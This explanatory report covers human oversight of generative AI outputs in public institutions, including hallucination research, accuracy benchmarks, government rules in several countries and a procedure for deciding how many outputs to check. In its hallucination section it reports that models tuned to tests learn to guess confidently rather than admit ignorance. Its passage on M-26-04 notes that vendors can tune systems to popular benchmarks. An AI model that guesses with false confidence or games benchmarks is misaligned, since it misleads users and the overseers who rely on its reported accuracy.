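# Human oversight of generative AI outputs in public institutions

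## Generated text, its errors and what oversight of it means

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or code in response to a request. Public bodies use it to draft letters and briefings, summarise case files, transcribe meetings and answer questions from the public. Each piece of content it produces is an output, and some outputs contain errors. Human oversight of outputs is the work people do to find those errors, correct them and learn how often they occur.

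### How a language model produces text

Most of these tools run on a large language model, a program whose developers have fitted billions of numerical settings to a vast collection of text. The UK government's guidance *AI Insights* (December 2025 version) describes the main steps. The software splits the request into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers that captures something of its meaning. It adds a marker for each token's position to preserve word order. Layers of calculation then weigh the tokens against one another and produce a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The choice usually involves some chance, which is one reason the same question can get different answers.

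Nothing in that loop checks whether the sentence is true. A likely continuation is often true because much of the training text was true, but the model can also invent a case number that looks like a real one. Many public-sector tools therefore use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a chosen set of documents and adds the matching passages to the request. This reduces factual errors a good deal but introduces others, because the search can fetch the wrong passage and the model can leave out a condition from the right one.

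### Why fluent text can be false

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Such an answer is usually called a hallucination, meaning generated content stated as fact with no basis in the sources or the world.

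Their explanation starts with pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a large body of text. Suppose someone mixes valid statements and random false ones in equal parts and uses the model to sort them, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which sorts badly must also generate errors:

$$\text{err} \geq 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

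Here err is the share of generated statements that are false, and err with the subscript "sort" is the share of statements that the model incorrectly sorts as valid or false. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones. This ratio is tiny for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the training text, and the authors argue that it is small after pretraining. The rate of false statements is therefore at least roughly double the rate of sorting errors. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model cannot reliably sort those missing from the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in that text, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong before any further training.

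Public administration contains many facts that, like birthdays, can't be inferred from other facts. Examples include the fee a council charges for a skip permit and the reference number of a circular.

Later training teaches models to output "I don't know" to some extent, but most tests of models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores zero, so developers who tune for the tests end up with models that guess. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would score better than a blank on average only when the chance of being right was above one half. The human ratings used in later training have a similar effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, a 2025 paper, notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.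 A confident tone is therefore poor evidence that an answer is right.

How much of this developers can fix is disputed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input, and concludes that the practical aim would be to manage and disclose hallucinations. But the proof does not establish how often errors must occur, and a tool that erred once in a million answers would be consistent with it. The SHS paper also cites evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty, which could help a tool flag doubtful answers.

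Models may well be hallucinating less than they did. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) points out that obvious errors are easy to catch, and that people who trust a tool more are less likely to notice its mistakes. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. The amount of checking a tool needs may therefore not fall in proportion to its error rate.

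### The main kinds of error

| Kind of error | Example | What a checker needs to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact or reference | A briefing cites a tribunal ruling that does not exist. | The cited source itself |
| Omission | A case summary leaves out the claimant's statement that she cannot climb stairs. | The whole of the original file |
| Misattributed statement | Minutes record the finance director's objection under the chair's name. | The recording, or someone who was there |
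| Outdated rule | A chatbot quotes the capital gains tax rates that the UK replaced in October 2024. | The current rule and its start date |
| Biased wording | Summaries call one tenant "aggressive" and another "upset" for the same conduct. | Comparable outputs side by side |
| Different answers to the same question | A chatbot gives one resident 14 days to appeal and the next resident 28. | The same question, asked many times |

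Invented references get most of the attention, partly because some have appeared in published official documents, but omissions are probably harder to catch. A summary can have perfect groundedness, meaning that the source text supports every statement in it, and still mislead because of what it omits. A checker who traces each sentence of the summary back to the source will find invented statements but won't notice what is missing.

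In a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how AI assistants answered questions about the news. According to Popular Information's *What happens when you trust AI for news*, 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, and 12% of direct quotations were inaccurate. The assistants tested are now more than a year old, and the study found improvement since an earlier BBC study, so these percentages are a poor guide to current products.

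Any such percentage also depends heavily on what counts as an error. The company Forum AI collected 12,542 answers from four chatbots for a 2026 audit. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that a question about the US midterm elections had a 90% chance of getting a materially flawed answer, where a flaw could be a factual error, a partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of election answers contained at least one factual error. A public body therefore has to write down a standard of accuracy before it can state an error rate, which is the share of outputs that fail that standard.

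### The Full Fact benchmark

Full Fact, a UK fact-checking charity, provides better evidence on the questions that citizens put to governments. Its *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports that an earlier trial found dozens of major errors when chatbots assessed false claims. The charity then set up a standing test and published the first results in October 2026 as *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff put the same questions to leading AI models every day for ten weeks. There were five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*. For this first phase, the team annotated by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple factual queries to contested topics such as voter ID and asylum support.

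They scored the answers on five criteria. Factuality means that claims are accurate and represent the evidence fairly. Transparency means that the answer cites good sources and admits uncertainty, and timeliness means that it reflects current information. Consistency means that the answer stays materially the same over time and across different phrasings of the question. Civic responsibility concerns balance on democratically important questions.

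The daily repetition makes occasional errors easier to catch. Suppose a chatbot gets a question wrong one time in five, independently each time. A tester who asks once has a 20% chance of seeing a wrong answer, while one who asks ten times has an 89% chance of seeing at least one. Ten weeks of daily questions allow about 70 attempts.

Full Fact describes the results as mixed. The models answered many of the questions reliably and accurately, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive topics. However, chatbots repeatedly presented old information as current or missed that a policy or figure had changed. Several gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations. Attribution to sources was uneven. In a handful of cases the answers were completely inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

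A council cannot infer its own chatbot's error rate from these results. Full Fact chose the 22 questions rather than sampling at random from what people ask, and a tool that draws only on a council's own pages may do better or worse than a general-purpose one. Answers about rules that start on a particular date or apply only in certain places are probably still the ones to check.

Researchers at the Open Data Institute, a UK research organisation, generated more than 22,000 pairs of citizen queries and answers from the government website GOV.UK. They used them to test 11 models on factuality, verbosity and how often they declined to answer. They found high variance, with "long tails" that undermine trust. A model with a good average can still give some people very bad answers. The synthetic queries are presumably tidier than real ones, since their answers are known to exist on the site.

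### Three uses of generated text

The same error does different damage depending on where the text goes.

In drafting and research, an official asks an AI system for a letter or a background note, edits it and puts their name to it. In principle, someone who knows the subject sees the output before anyone relies on it. There is often no single source text to compare it with, so the main worries are invented content and outdated rules. The verification burden, meaning the time and effort spent checking, falls on the official who hoped to save time.

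Summaries and transcripts are different because they can be checked against a source, such as a recording, a case file or a set of consultation responses. But summaries are meant to save people from reading the source, so it is tempting to skip the check. Once the text enters a record, later readers treat it as evidence of what happened. A social worker who opens the file two years later has no reason to doubt a sentence in it, and by then the recording may be gone.

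When a chatbot answers the public directly, no member of staff sees the answer first. People usually ask because they do not know the rule, so they are badly placed to notice a wrong answer. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, drawing on the Open Data Institute's work, reports that people also tend to follow incorrect advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of error or trust the system's judgement over their own.

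Text also moves between these uses. A call handler may read a chatbot's answer aloud to a caller, and a rough draft becomes a record when someone saves it to a case file.

### Checking outputs and reviewing decisions

Oversight of outputs means checking whether a text is accurate, complete, current and fairly worded. In human review of an automated decision, the reviewer judges whether the outcome for a particular person, such as a refused benefit, was right, and must have the authority to change it.

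Checking a generated text is a different task from reviewing a decision based on it. Suppose a tool summarises a disability claimant's medical file and leaves out a diagnosis. Someone checking the output compares the summary with the file and puts the diagnosis back. Someone reviewing the refusal of the claim asks whether the law and the evidence support it, and if that reviewer works from the same summary, they will confirm the mistake in good faith. A refusal based on a flawless summary can still be unlawful. Most generated text, such as minutes, briefings and answers about opening hours, involves no decision about anyone, so review of decisions does not cover it.

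Official language tends to blur the two jobs. *AI Insights* uses "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which people "review, correct and approve system output", which could describe either job. A body that uses the phrase in a policy should specify which job it means, because the staff, skills and legal duties differ.

### The parts of oversight

According to *AI Insights*, a person may need to check outputs "some or all of the time", depending on the use. Pre-release review means checking every output before anyone relies on it. It is the only part of oversight that can stop a particular letter from being sent with a wrong date. Its weakness is that the reviewer sees one output at a time, so two letters that give different deadlines can each look fine.

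In sampling review, people check a sample of past outputs to estimate how often the tool errs. This can reveal patterns that no single document shows, such as errors doubling after a supplier changed the model, or summaries describing one group of tenants more harshly than another. Sampling comes too late for the people who received the sampled outputs, and it often misses rare errors. If one answer in a thousand is dangerously wrong, a random sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing none.

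Feedback channels let staff or the public report problems, including errors that reviewers lack the facts to catch. A woman who attended a meeting knows that she never said the words attributed to her in the minutes, and a man who finds an office locked knows that the opening hours he was given were wrong. But people report only what they notice, so convincing falsehoods go unreported and the number of complaints does not show the error rate. Reports are also of little use without a log of requests and answers, because staff who investigate a complaint by asking the chatbot again may get a different answer. *AI Insights* recommends keeping such a log during development and testing and making it available for audit in live use.

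A limitation notice is a message telling users what a tool cannot do or where it is likely to err. It can let readers catch errors that depend on their own circumstances, though it detects nothing by itself. For example, an answer about prescription charges may be correct for England but wrong for the person in Cardiff who asked. A reviewer who sees only the text cannot spot this error, but a notice that the tool covers only England gives the person who asked a chance to do so.

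Training affects how many errors the other checks catch, though it finds none on its own. A reviewer who has learned that summaries omit things will open the file to check. Training also reaches outputs that the formal checks miss, such as a paragraph that an official generates with a public chatbot and pastes into a report without telling anyone.

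## What governments require

Government rules on generative AI commonly mention human review, feedback, training and warnings to users, but few require them just because a text is AI-generated. The binding duties mostly apply to decisions about people. A tool that summarises a disability claimant's file may therefore be covered only if it counts as part of the decision on the claim. The US, Canada, the UK and the EU differ on when a tool counts as part of a decision.

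### US rules for high-impact AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House office that sets management policy for US federal agencies. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (memorandum M-25-21), its director, Russell Vought (2025), set minimum practices for what he called high-impact AI. The memorandum binds executive agencies, including independent regulators. It does not cover national security systems, and the intelligence agencies need not follow the minimum practices.

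AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as civil rights, access to government services, or health and safety. Agencies must presume that certain uses are high-impact, including deciding benefit claims, screening applicants for federal jobs, and translating for an interaction that directly informs an agency decision. An official who concludes that such a use is not high-impact must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons.

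Before deploying high-impact AI, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team must review. Once the tool is live, the agency must have people periodically check it, "where feasible", for harm to performance or security and for possible breaches of privacy and civil rights law. Operators must get periodic training specific to the system and to how the agency uses it. People affected by an AI-enabled decision must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". The agency must also let end users and the public submit feedback, "where appropriate", and must use that feedback in its decisions about the tool.

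The qualifiers leave a lot to the agency's judgement, but agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they follow the practices, and they must safely stop using any high-impact tool that does not comply. The chief AI officer can waive a practice after finding in writing that it would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations, and must recertify each waiver every year. Pilots are also exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them and they are limited in scale and duration, though M-25-21 gives no figure for either limit.

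For AI uses that are not classed as high-impact, the main safeguard is the agency's own generative AI policy. The memo is unclear about whether the policy is mandatory. Its list of governance duties opens with "Agency heads must", but under the item on generative AI, agencies "should" develop a policy with adequate safeguards and oversight mechanisms within 270 days. A table at the end lists the policy among the required actions. Either way, each agency decides what its policy contains, so an agency that uses a chatbot to draft routine letters could comply without ever checking a sample of them.

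### Human review as a way out of the rules

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, advised agencies that AI generally does not count as high-impact when it writes job announcements, helps evaluate applicants or reviews files before an offer, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM reasoned that an output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the work product. Agencies then no longer have to carry out pre-deployment testing, impact assessments or monitoring.

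Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that the safeguards would not apply to a tool that assesses a candidate, writes a summary and recommends what to do. He told FedScoop that such a tool would probably have a large influence on who gets the job. OPM had partly anticipated this objection, explaining in its memo that human oversight alone does not exempt a tool. The exemption depends on whether the independent review provides its own justification for the decision.

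OPM's reading fits the text of M-25-21, which allows AI to inform a decision without being a principal basis for it. But the reading assumes that reviewers judge applications independently, which the agency no longer has to establish. If a recruiter reads the generated summary and only skims the application, the review was not independent, and the summary may in effect have decided the outcome. Automation bias makes this a realistic concern, and the practices no longer required include the monitoring and system-specific training that could reveal it. An agency relying on the exemption would be wise to keep some record of what its reviewers open and how often they depart from the tool's recommendation.

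### M-26-04 and the "truth-seeking" standard

OMB's second memo, M-26-04, reaches ordinary drafting tools too, because it applies to any large language model that an agency buys, whatever the use. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, was carrying out an executive order of July 2025 called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order sets two principles:

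- "Truth-seeking" means that models shall answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- "Ideological neutrality" means that models shall be nonpartisan tools, and that developers shall not intentionally build partisan judgements into outputs unless the user prompts for those judgements or can readily see them.

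New contracts must include terms on compliance with both principles. Agencies had to update their procurement policies by 11 March 2026 and include a process for agency users to report outputs that violate the principles. Vendors must separately provide a way to give feedback on such outputs, and a general inbox is enough. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, user resources such as tutorials, and at least some of the model, system or data cards, which summarize how a model works and its known risks. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

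M-26-04 does not require anyone to count, answer or publish the reports. It is also unclear what staff should report. One wrong answer, such as an incorrect filing deadline, might be a violation because the model has not answered a factual question truthfully. A violation might equally require a pattern of wrong answers, or a vendor's refusal to correct them.

Merve Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, argues that models cannot meet the truth-seeking standard because they reproduce patterns in their training data and have no mechanism for determining whether a statement is factual. This is roughly right about how a model predicts text, but a buyer can still require accurate answers, however the model produces them, and people can check those answers against the record, as Full Fact's annotators did. Hickok also claims that a model can at best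 supply the address of a relevant website, which is too pessimistic about current tools that retrieve documents and answer from them.

Hickok's objections about measurement are stronger. M-26-04 contains no test questions or pass mark, and it does not require an independent evaluator or a particular level of detail in the cards. Agencies may ask for a vendor's own bias evaluations and benchmark scores but do not have to, and she points out that vendors can tune their systems to do well on popular benchmarks. Industry has a related complaint. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of federal purchasing, drafted a standard contract clause containing the two principles, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that GSA revised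 the draft after pushback from suppliers and asked for comments again in June 2026. In its response that August, the trade body ACT (2026) asked that any final rule disclose how models will be evaluated against the principles. A critic of the vendors and a body representing technology firms are both asking how compliance will be judged, so the gap is probably real.

Hickok also objects that feedback usually reaches only the vendor, which has an interest in playing it down. M-26-04 partly addresses this by requiring an internal reporting process for agency staff as well. It gives the public no way to send feedback to the government, and M-25-21 requires a public feedback option only for high-impact AI.

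Existing contracts are another weak point. Agencies "should" amend them "to the extent practicable", at the latest before exercising an option to extend. According to Hickok, xAI signed an 18-month contract in September 2025 to supply its Grok model to federal agencies. Unless amended early, that contract could run without the new terms until about March 2027, or for about 15 of the memo's 24 months. Hickok also says that civil society groups, including her own, complained to OMB that Grok was neither neutral nor objective. If the administration then kept expanding Grok's use, as she reports, the remedy depends on officials' willingness to use it.

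There is still a decent case for the standard. Agencies should make the relevant terms material to payment, which helps them justify terminating a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Requiring models to acknowledge uncertainty also counters the guessing that Kalai and colleagues traced to common tests. The US government is such a large customer that it could give developers a commercial reason to value admissions of ignorance, at least if it measured how often models make them. Hickok herself calls the memo a good starting point.

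### Whether the September 2026 order changed the memos

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in official documents. The order did not change either memo, because it applies to future documents and leaves existing ones as they are until someone amends them, according to Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Jennifer Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that the legal definition of AI also stays the same for now. OMB had not replaced either memo as of 24 June 2026, the date of the newest entry on a White House list of its memoranda.

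Since Trump's rebrand of AI as "superintelligence", federal agencies have used both terms. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported in December that some agencies were still using "AI". A search for an agency's current policy should therefore include both terms.

### United Kingdom

The UK Government (2025) published the *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* in February as guidance for departments and other public sector organisations. Its fourth principle calls for "meaningful human control at the right stages", and says people should validate any high-risk decision that AI has influenced. This is broader than the US test, since AI can influence a decision without being a principal basis for it, but the playbook is advisory.

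For tools that answer too quickly for anyone to review the reply first, such as chatbots, the Playbook requires human control at other stages. Teams should test the product fully before deployment, check the live tool regularly, and have systems that let users report issues and prompt a human review. Chatbot replies should carry a label saying that an automated system wrote them. Staff should take the free AI courses on the civil service's learning site, and organisations should document their review and escalation processes.

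The Playbook requires central departments and some arm's length bodies to publish a record, under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, of any algorithmic tool they use in decision-making processes. Councils are encouraged, but not required, to do the same. Publishing a record discloses that a tool exists but does not by itself oblige anyone to check the tool's output.

Since the Playbook came out, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, with Articles 22A to 22D. Article 22 gave people a right not to face a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, subject to a few exceptions. Public bodies may now make such decisions more freely if they tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and offer human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions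 that rely on especially sensitive data, such as health information.

Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". The effect on the disability claimant is similar to that of OPM's reading in the US. If an official takes a meaningful part in the refusal, these safeguards do not apply, even if a generated summary shaped the official's thinking. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. Ordinary data protection duties, including the duty to keep personal data accurate, still apply to the summary.

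### Canada

Canada's binding Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that make administrative decisions or support them, even when an officer reviews the output. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence* gives the example of using a tool to summarize a client's data. The summary can affect how an officer views the case, so the department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and meet requirements on transparency, quality assurance and procedural fairness. The directive does not cover research, brainstorming or routine correspondence.

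The guide is advice to federal institutions, organised under six principles with the acronym FASTER. Generated content should be *fair*, and institutions should be *accountable* for its accuracy and legality. They should keep information *secure*, be *transparent* about their use of the tools, make sure staff are *educated* about their strengths and weaknesses, and use generative AI only where it is *relevant* to a need.

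The Government of Canada's guide is more specific about checking outputs than the US or UK texts. It says users should compare content with trusted sources or ask a colleague with expertise to review it, even if the tool seems reliable, and should not use content whose quality they cannot confirm. It also advises against using generative AI at all "when factual accuracy or data integrity is needed". Read literally, that would rule out nearly all official writing, yet the guide allows officials to draft briefing notes with these tools if they make sure the result is accurate. The advice presumably means that officials should not treat the tool as the source of a fact.

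Institutions that deploy a tool should monitor its performance continuously and document problems. If the tool misses its performance targets, they should pause deployment and update it. They should compare quality in English and French, tell users about the tool's capabilities and limitations, and offer them another way to get in touch. The guide also makes institutions responsible for giving employees access to training and helping them learn to detect inaccurate content. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* (2026) builds on this by recommending that departments track their AI uses and measure performance throughout a tool's life. It gives departments' chief data officers a leading role, but again mostly as advice.

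### New Zealand and Australia

New Zealand relies on non-binding guidance. The Government Chief Digital Officer's 2025 *Responsible AI Guidance for the Public Service: GenAI* covers accuracy, staff skills and openness about AI use. Many agencies have also signed the voluntary Algorithm Charter, which commits them to human oversight and to providing a way to challenge decisions informed by algorithms.

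Australia has gone further in making its rules mandatory. Its *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* binds most federal departments and agencies, with exceptions for defence and intelligence. Each agency must name accountable officials and publish a statement on how it uses AI. The statement must cover how the agency monitors deployed systems, so outsiders can at least ask whether the monitoring took place. Version 2.0, which took effect in December 2025, also requires agencies to keep an internal register of AI uses, assess the impact of those uses that are in scope, and train staff.

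### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act binds both public and private bodies. As adopted in 2024, Article 4 requires organisations that supply or use AI to take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff have sufficient AI literacy. This requirement applies to ordinary drafting assistants as well as tools for assessing benefit claims.

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act apply only to high-risk systems, which include tools that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. Article 14 requires the supplier to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override an output. Article 26 requires the body that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That body must also monitor the system in line with the supplier's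 instructions and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

A system that only performs a preparatory task can fall outside the high-risk category, unless it profiles people. A tool that only condenses the claimant's file might therefore be exempt from Articles 14 and 26, while one that also rates her ability to work probably would not be. Human review also affects labelling. Under Article 50, a body that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that the text is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

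In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this scheme's high-risk duties, which cover uses such as benefit decisions, from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. It also proposed replacing the Article 4 training duty with a duty on the Commission and member states to encourage AI literacy. A public body should check the consolidated text on both points before relying on the 2024 wording.

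### How many outputs, and how many errors

None of these instruments specifies how many outputs to check or what error rate is acceptable. M-25-21 calls for "periodic" reviews, and the Playbook calls for "regular" checks. Canadian institutions should meet performance targets they choose themselves. The EU Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and suppliers to declare the metrics, but it sets no threshold. An agency could read ten chatbot answers once a year and plausibly claim to conduct periodic human review, but such a small sample would miss all but the most common errors.

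A single acceptable error rate for all tools would make little sense, because a limit strict enough for advice about asylum support would make the minutes of a team meeting not worth automating. But a government could still require each body to set its own limit in writing. M-25-21 comes closest to requiring this. Its impact assessment must support the expected benefit with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis" and compare the tool with existing agency processes.

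That comparison suggests one way to choose a figure. Suppose caseworkers' own summaries leave out an important fact in 4 cases out of 100. The agency could refuse to use a tool that does worse, and require a lower rate where an omission could cause someone to lose their income. However, because the assessment allows "qualitative analysis", an agency can complete it without measuring either rate.

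The texts also give little detail about what happens after a check. M-25-21 requires agencies to use feedback but sets no deadline for acting on it, and the Playbook's opening principles call for a human review of reported issues without specifying who should carry it out. The texts' descriptions of what tools cannot do also become outdated quickly. The Government of Canada illustrates outdated knowledge with ChatGPT-3.5, whose training data ended in early 2022, and the Playbook's statement that AI systems "lack reasoning" no longer fits current models well. A public body that copied either description into a limitation notice would warn users about the wrong weaknesses.

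| Instrument | Whom it covers | Mandatory | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 (US) | Federal agencies, except for national security systems | For high-impact AI: testing, periodic human review where feasible, system-specific training, and a feedback option where appropriate | Recording the known limits of purchased tools |
| M-26-04 (US) | Federal agencies that buy language models | Contract terms on the two principles, a reporting process for agency users, and a vendor feedback mechanism | Amending existing contracts where practicable |
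| AI Playbook (UK) | Government departments and the wider public sector | Transparency records, for in-scope bodies that use algorithmic tools in decision-making | Regular checks of live tools, user reports that prompt human review, training, and labels on automated replies |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | Public and private bodies | Safeguards for significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | None |
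| Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada) | Federal institutions within its scope | Impact assessment and quality assurance for systems that make or support administrative decisions | None |
| Generative AI guide (Canada) | Federal institutions | Nothing new of its own | Review of all generated content, ongoing monitoring, training, and published limitations |
| GenAI guidance (New Zealand) | Public service agencies | Nothing | Attention to accuracy, staff skills and openness about use |
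| AI policy, version 2.0 (Australia) | Most federal departments and agencies | Accountable officials, public statements, a register of uses, impact assessments for uses in scope, and staff training | Further practices that each agency can adapt |
| AI Act, 2024 text (EU) | Public and private bodies that supply or use AI | AI literacy measures for all; competent oversight, monitoring and logs for high-risk systems | Voluntary codes for other systems |

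## Deciding which outputs to check, and when

The rules leave the amount of checking open, so each public body has to decide how much each use needs. An official might ask the same tool for an invitation to a retirement lunch and for a summary of a child protection meeting. Staff can check every output before release or check a sample afterwards, or the body can decide not to use the tool for that purpose.

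### A procedure for choosing

Start by describing the use in one sentence that covers who will read the text and what they will do with it. "Drafting" is too vague to classify, but "drafting replies to complaints about missed bin collections" is specific enough. Then answer five questions:

1. What harm could an error do? Consider the worst error the tool might realistically make, which is seldom the most common one.
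2. Could the body reverse the harm? It can correct the opening hours on a web page within minutes, but a resident who misses an appeal deadline because of a wrong date may lose the appeal for good.
3. Who would notice the error, and would they notice before it did harm?
4. How many outputs will there be, and how many hours can qualified staff spend checking them?
5. Does the user need an answer at once?

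If an error could do serious harm, staff should check every output before release, unless someone would reliably notice the error in time for the public body to undo it. For other uses, checking a sample is enough. The volume and speed of outputs determine whether staff can do the checking. If a use requires a check of every output and the public body cannot provide one, it should not use the tool for that purpose.

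A shortage of reviewers doesn't make errors less harmful, so it doesn't justify checking only a sample of outputs instead of all of them. When managers run short of reviewers, it is better to narrow the tool's use until checking a sample is enough. For example, they could let it draft the agenda of a case conference but not the record of it.

| | Internal briefing | Case summary in a social care file | Public chatbot |
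|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from an error | Officials act on false information | Someone loses protection or faces an unwarranted intervention | From a wasted trip to a lost entitlement |
| Reversible? | Usually, until others cite it or act on it | Often not | Depends on the topic |
| Who would notice? | A reader who knows the subject | Someone who was at the meeting | Seldom the person asking |
| Volume | Low | High, but spread across many staff | Possibly thousands of answers a day |
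| Instant answer needed? | No | No | Yes |
| Decision | Check every briefing before circulation | Check every summary before it enters the file | Sample low-harm topics; no generated answers on the rest |

Checking every briefing is affordable because there are few of them. An author who doesn't know the subject needs a colleague who does.

The case for checking every social care summary is much stronger. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a UK research body, studied AI transcription tools in 17 local authorities. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that social workers there had caught serious inaccuracies, including false reports of suicidal ideation. Only someone who was at the meeting can be sure that such a statement is false, and memories fade, so the check should happen within a day or so. Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland requires staff to edit and take ownership of every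 note before copying it into the case system, as its director of social work, Stephen Morgan, explains in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* First-line managers provide further quality assurance.

The information commissioner in Victoria, Australia, banned generative AI in child protection after a worker used ChatGPT to draft documents. The output had called a doll used for sexual purposes an "age-appropriate toy" (Sleep, Maitra and colleagues, 2025, *AI is being used in social services*).

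Checking every answer from a public chatbot before the user sees it is impractical. If the chatbot gave 2,000 answers a day and each check took three minutes, the checks would take 100 hours a day, or about 14 full-time staff, and every user would have to wait. The public body should instead sort questions by topic. Staff can check a sample of answers on low-risk topics such as library hours. Where a wrong answer could cause someone to lose their home or their right to appeal, the chatbot should link to a page that staff have approved or pass the user to a person. The software may misclassify some conversations, such as a question about bins that also mentions rent arrears, so the sample should include conversations it classed as harmless.

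### The verification burden

Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, argues in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), available from the Kansas Press Association, that the time and mental energy spent checking AI outputs often offset the productivity gains. She also cites research that found real improvements in office work, and writes that the evidence does not establish a universal verification "tax". *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026), a Futurism article from November 2026, relies mainly on Feigh's essay but makes a broader claim. According to its headline, AI's errors are erasing any productivity gains that would make it useful at work, and the article concludes that AI is "simply much more trouble than it's worth".

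Feigh gives several reasons why checking is hard. A writer generally knows when a letter is finished, but a checker doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what form it would take, so it is unclear when to stop. The time needed is also hard to predict, because each error found has to be corrected and the result checked again. Checking can feel pointless when it finds nothing wrong, and people may gradually become less vigilant when a tool is usually reliable.

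Her most striking figure comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). In this trial, sixteen software developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, yet the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster. Feigh writes that completion times rose when a verification step was included, but the trial varied access to AI, not verification. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of the developers' time. Without that work the tasks would still have taken roughly 8% longer, so checking probably explains only part of the delay.

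The 19% figure is also out of date. METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the trial, began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. It estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten returning developers and 4% less for 47 new recruits. Both estimates are statistically compatible with no effect, but METR thinks they probably understate the gain, because many developers left out tasks they did not want to do without AI. The more lasting lesson for a public body is that people misjudge their own speed, so it should time the work rather than rely on a staff survey, which could easily show a saving that doesn't exist.

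Feigh also cites research showing that people are less likely to fix a mistake when fixing it takes more work. In that experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions tables, including some errors the researchers had planted. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong accepted more wrong figures, but they also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not fall. Whether that is acceptable depends on the document. In a social care file, a missed error usually does far more harm than a needless query, so reviewers should be able to flag a doubtful sentence without rewriting it on the spot.

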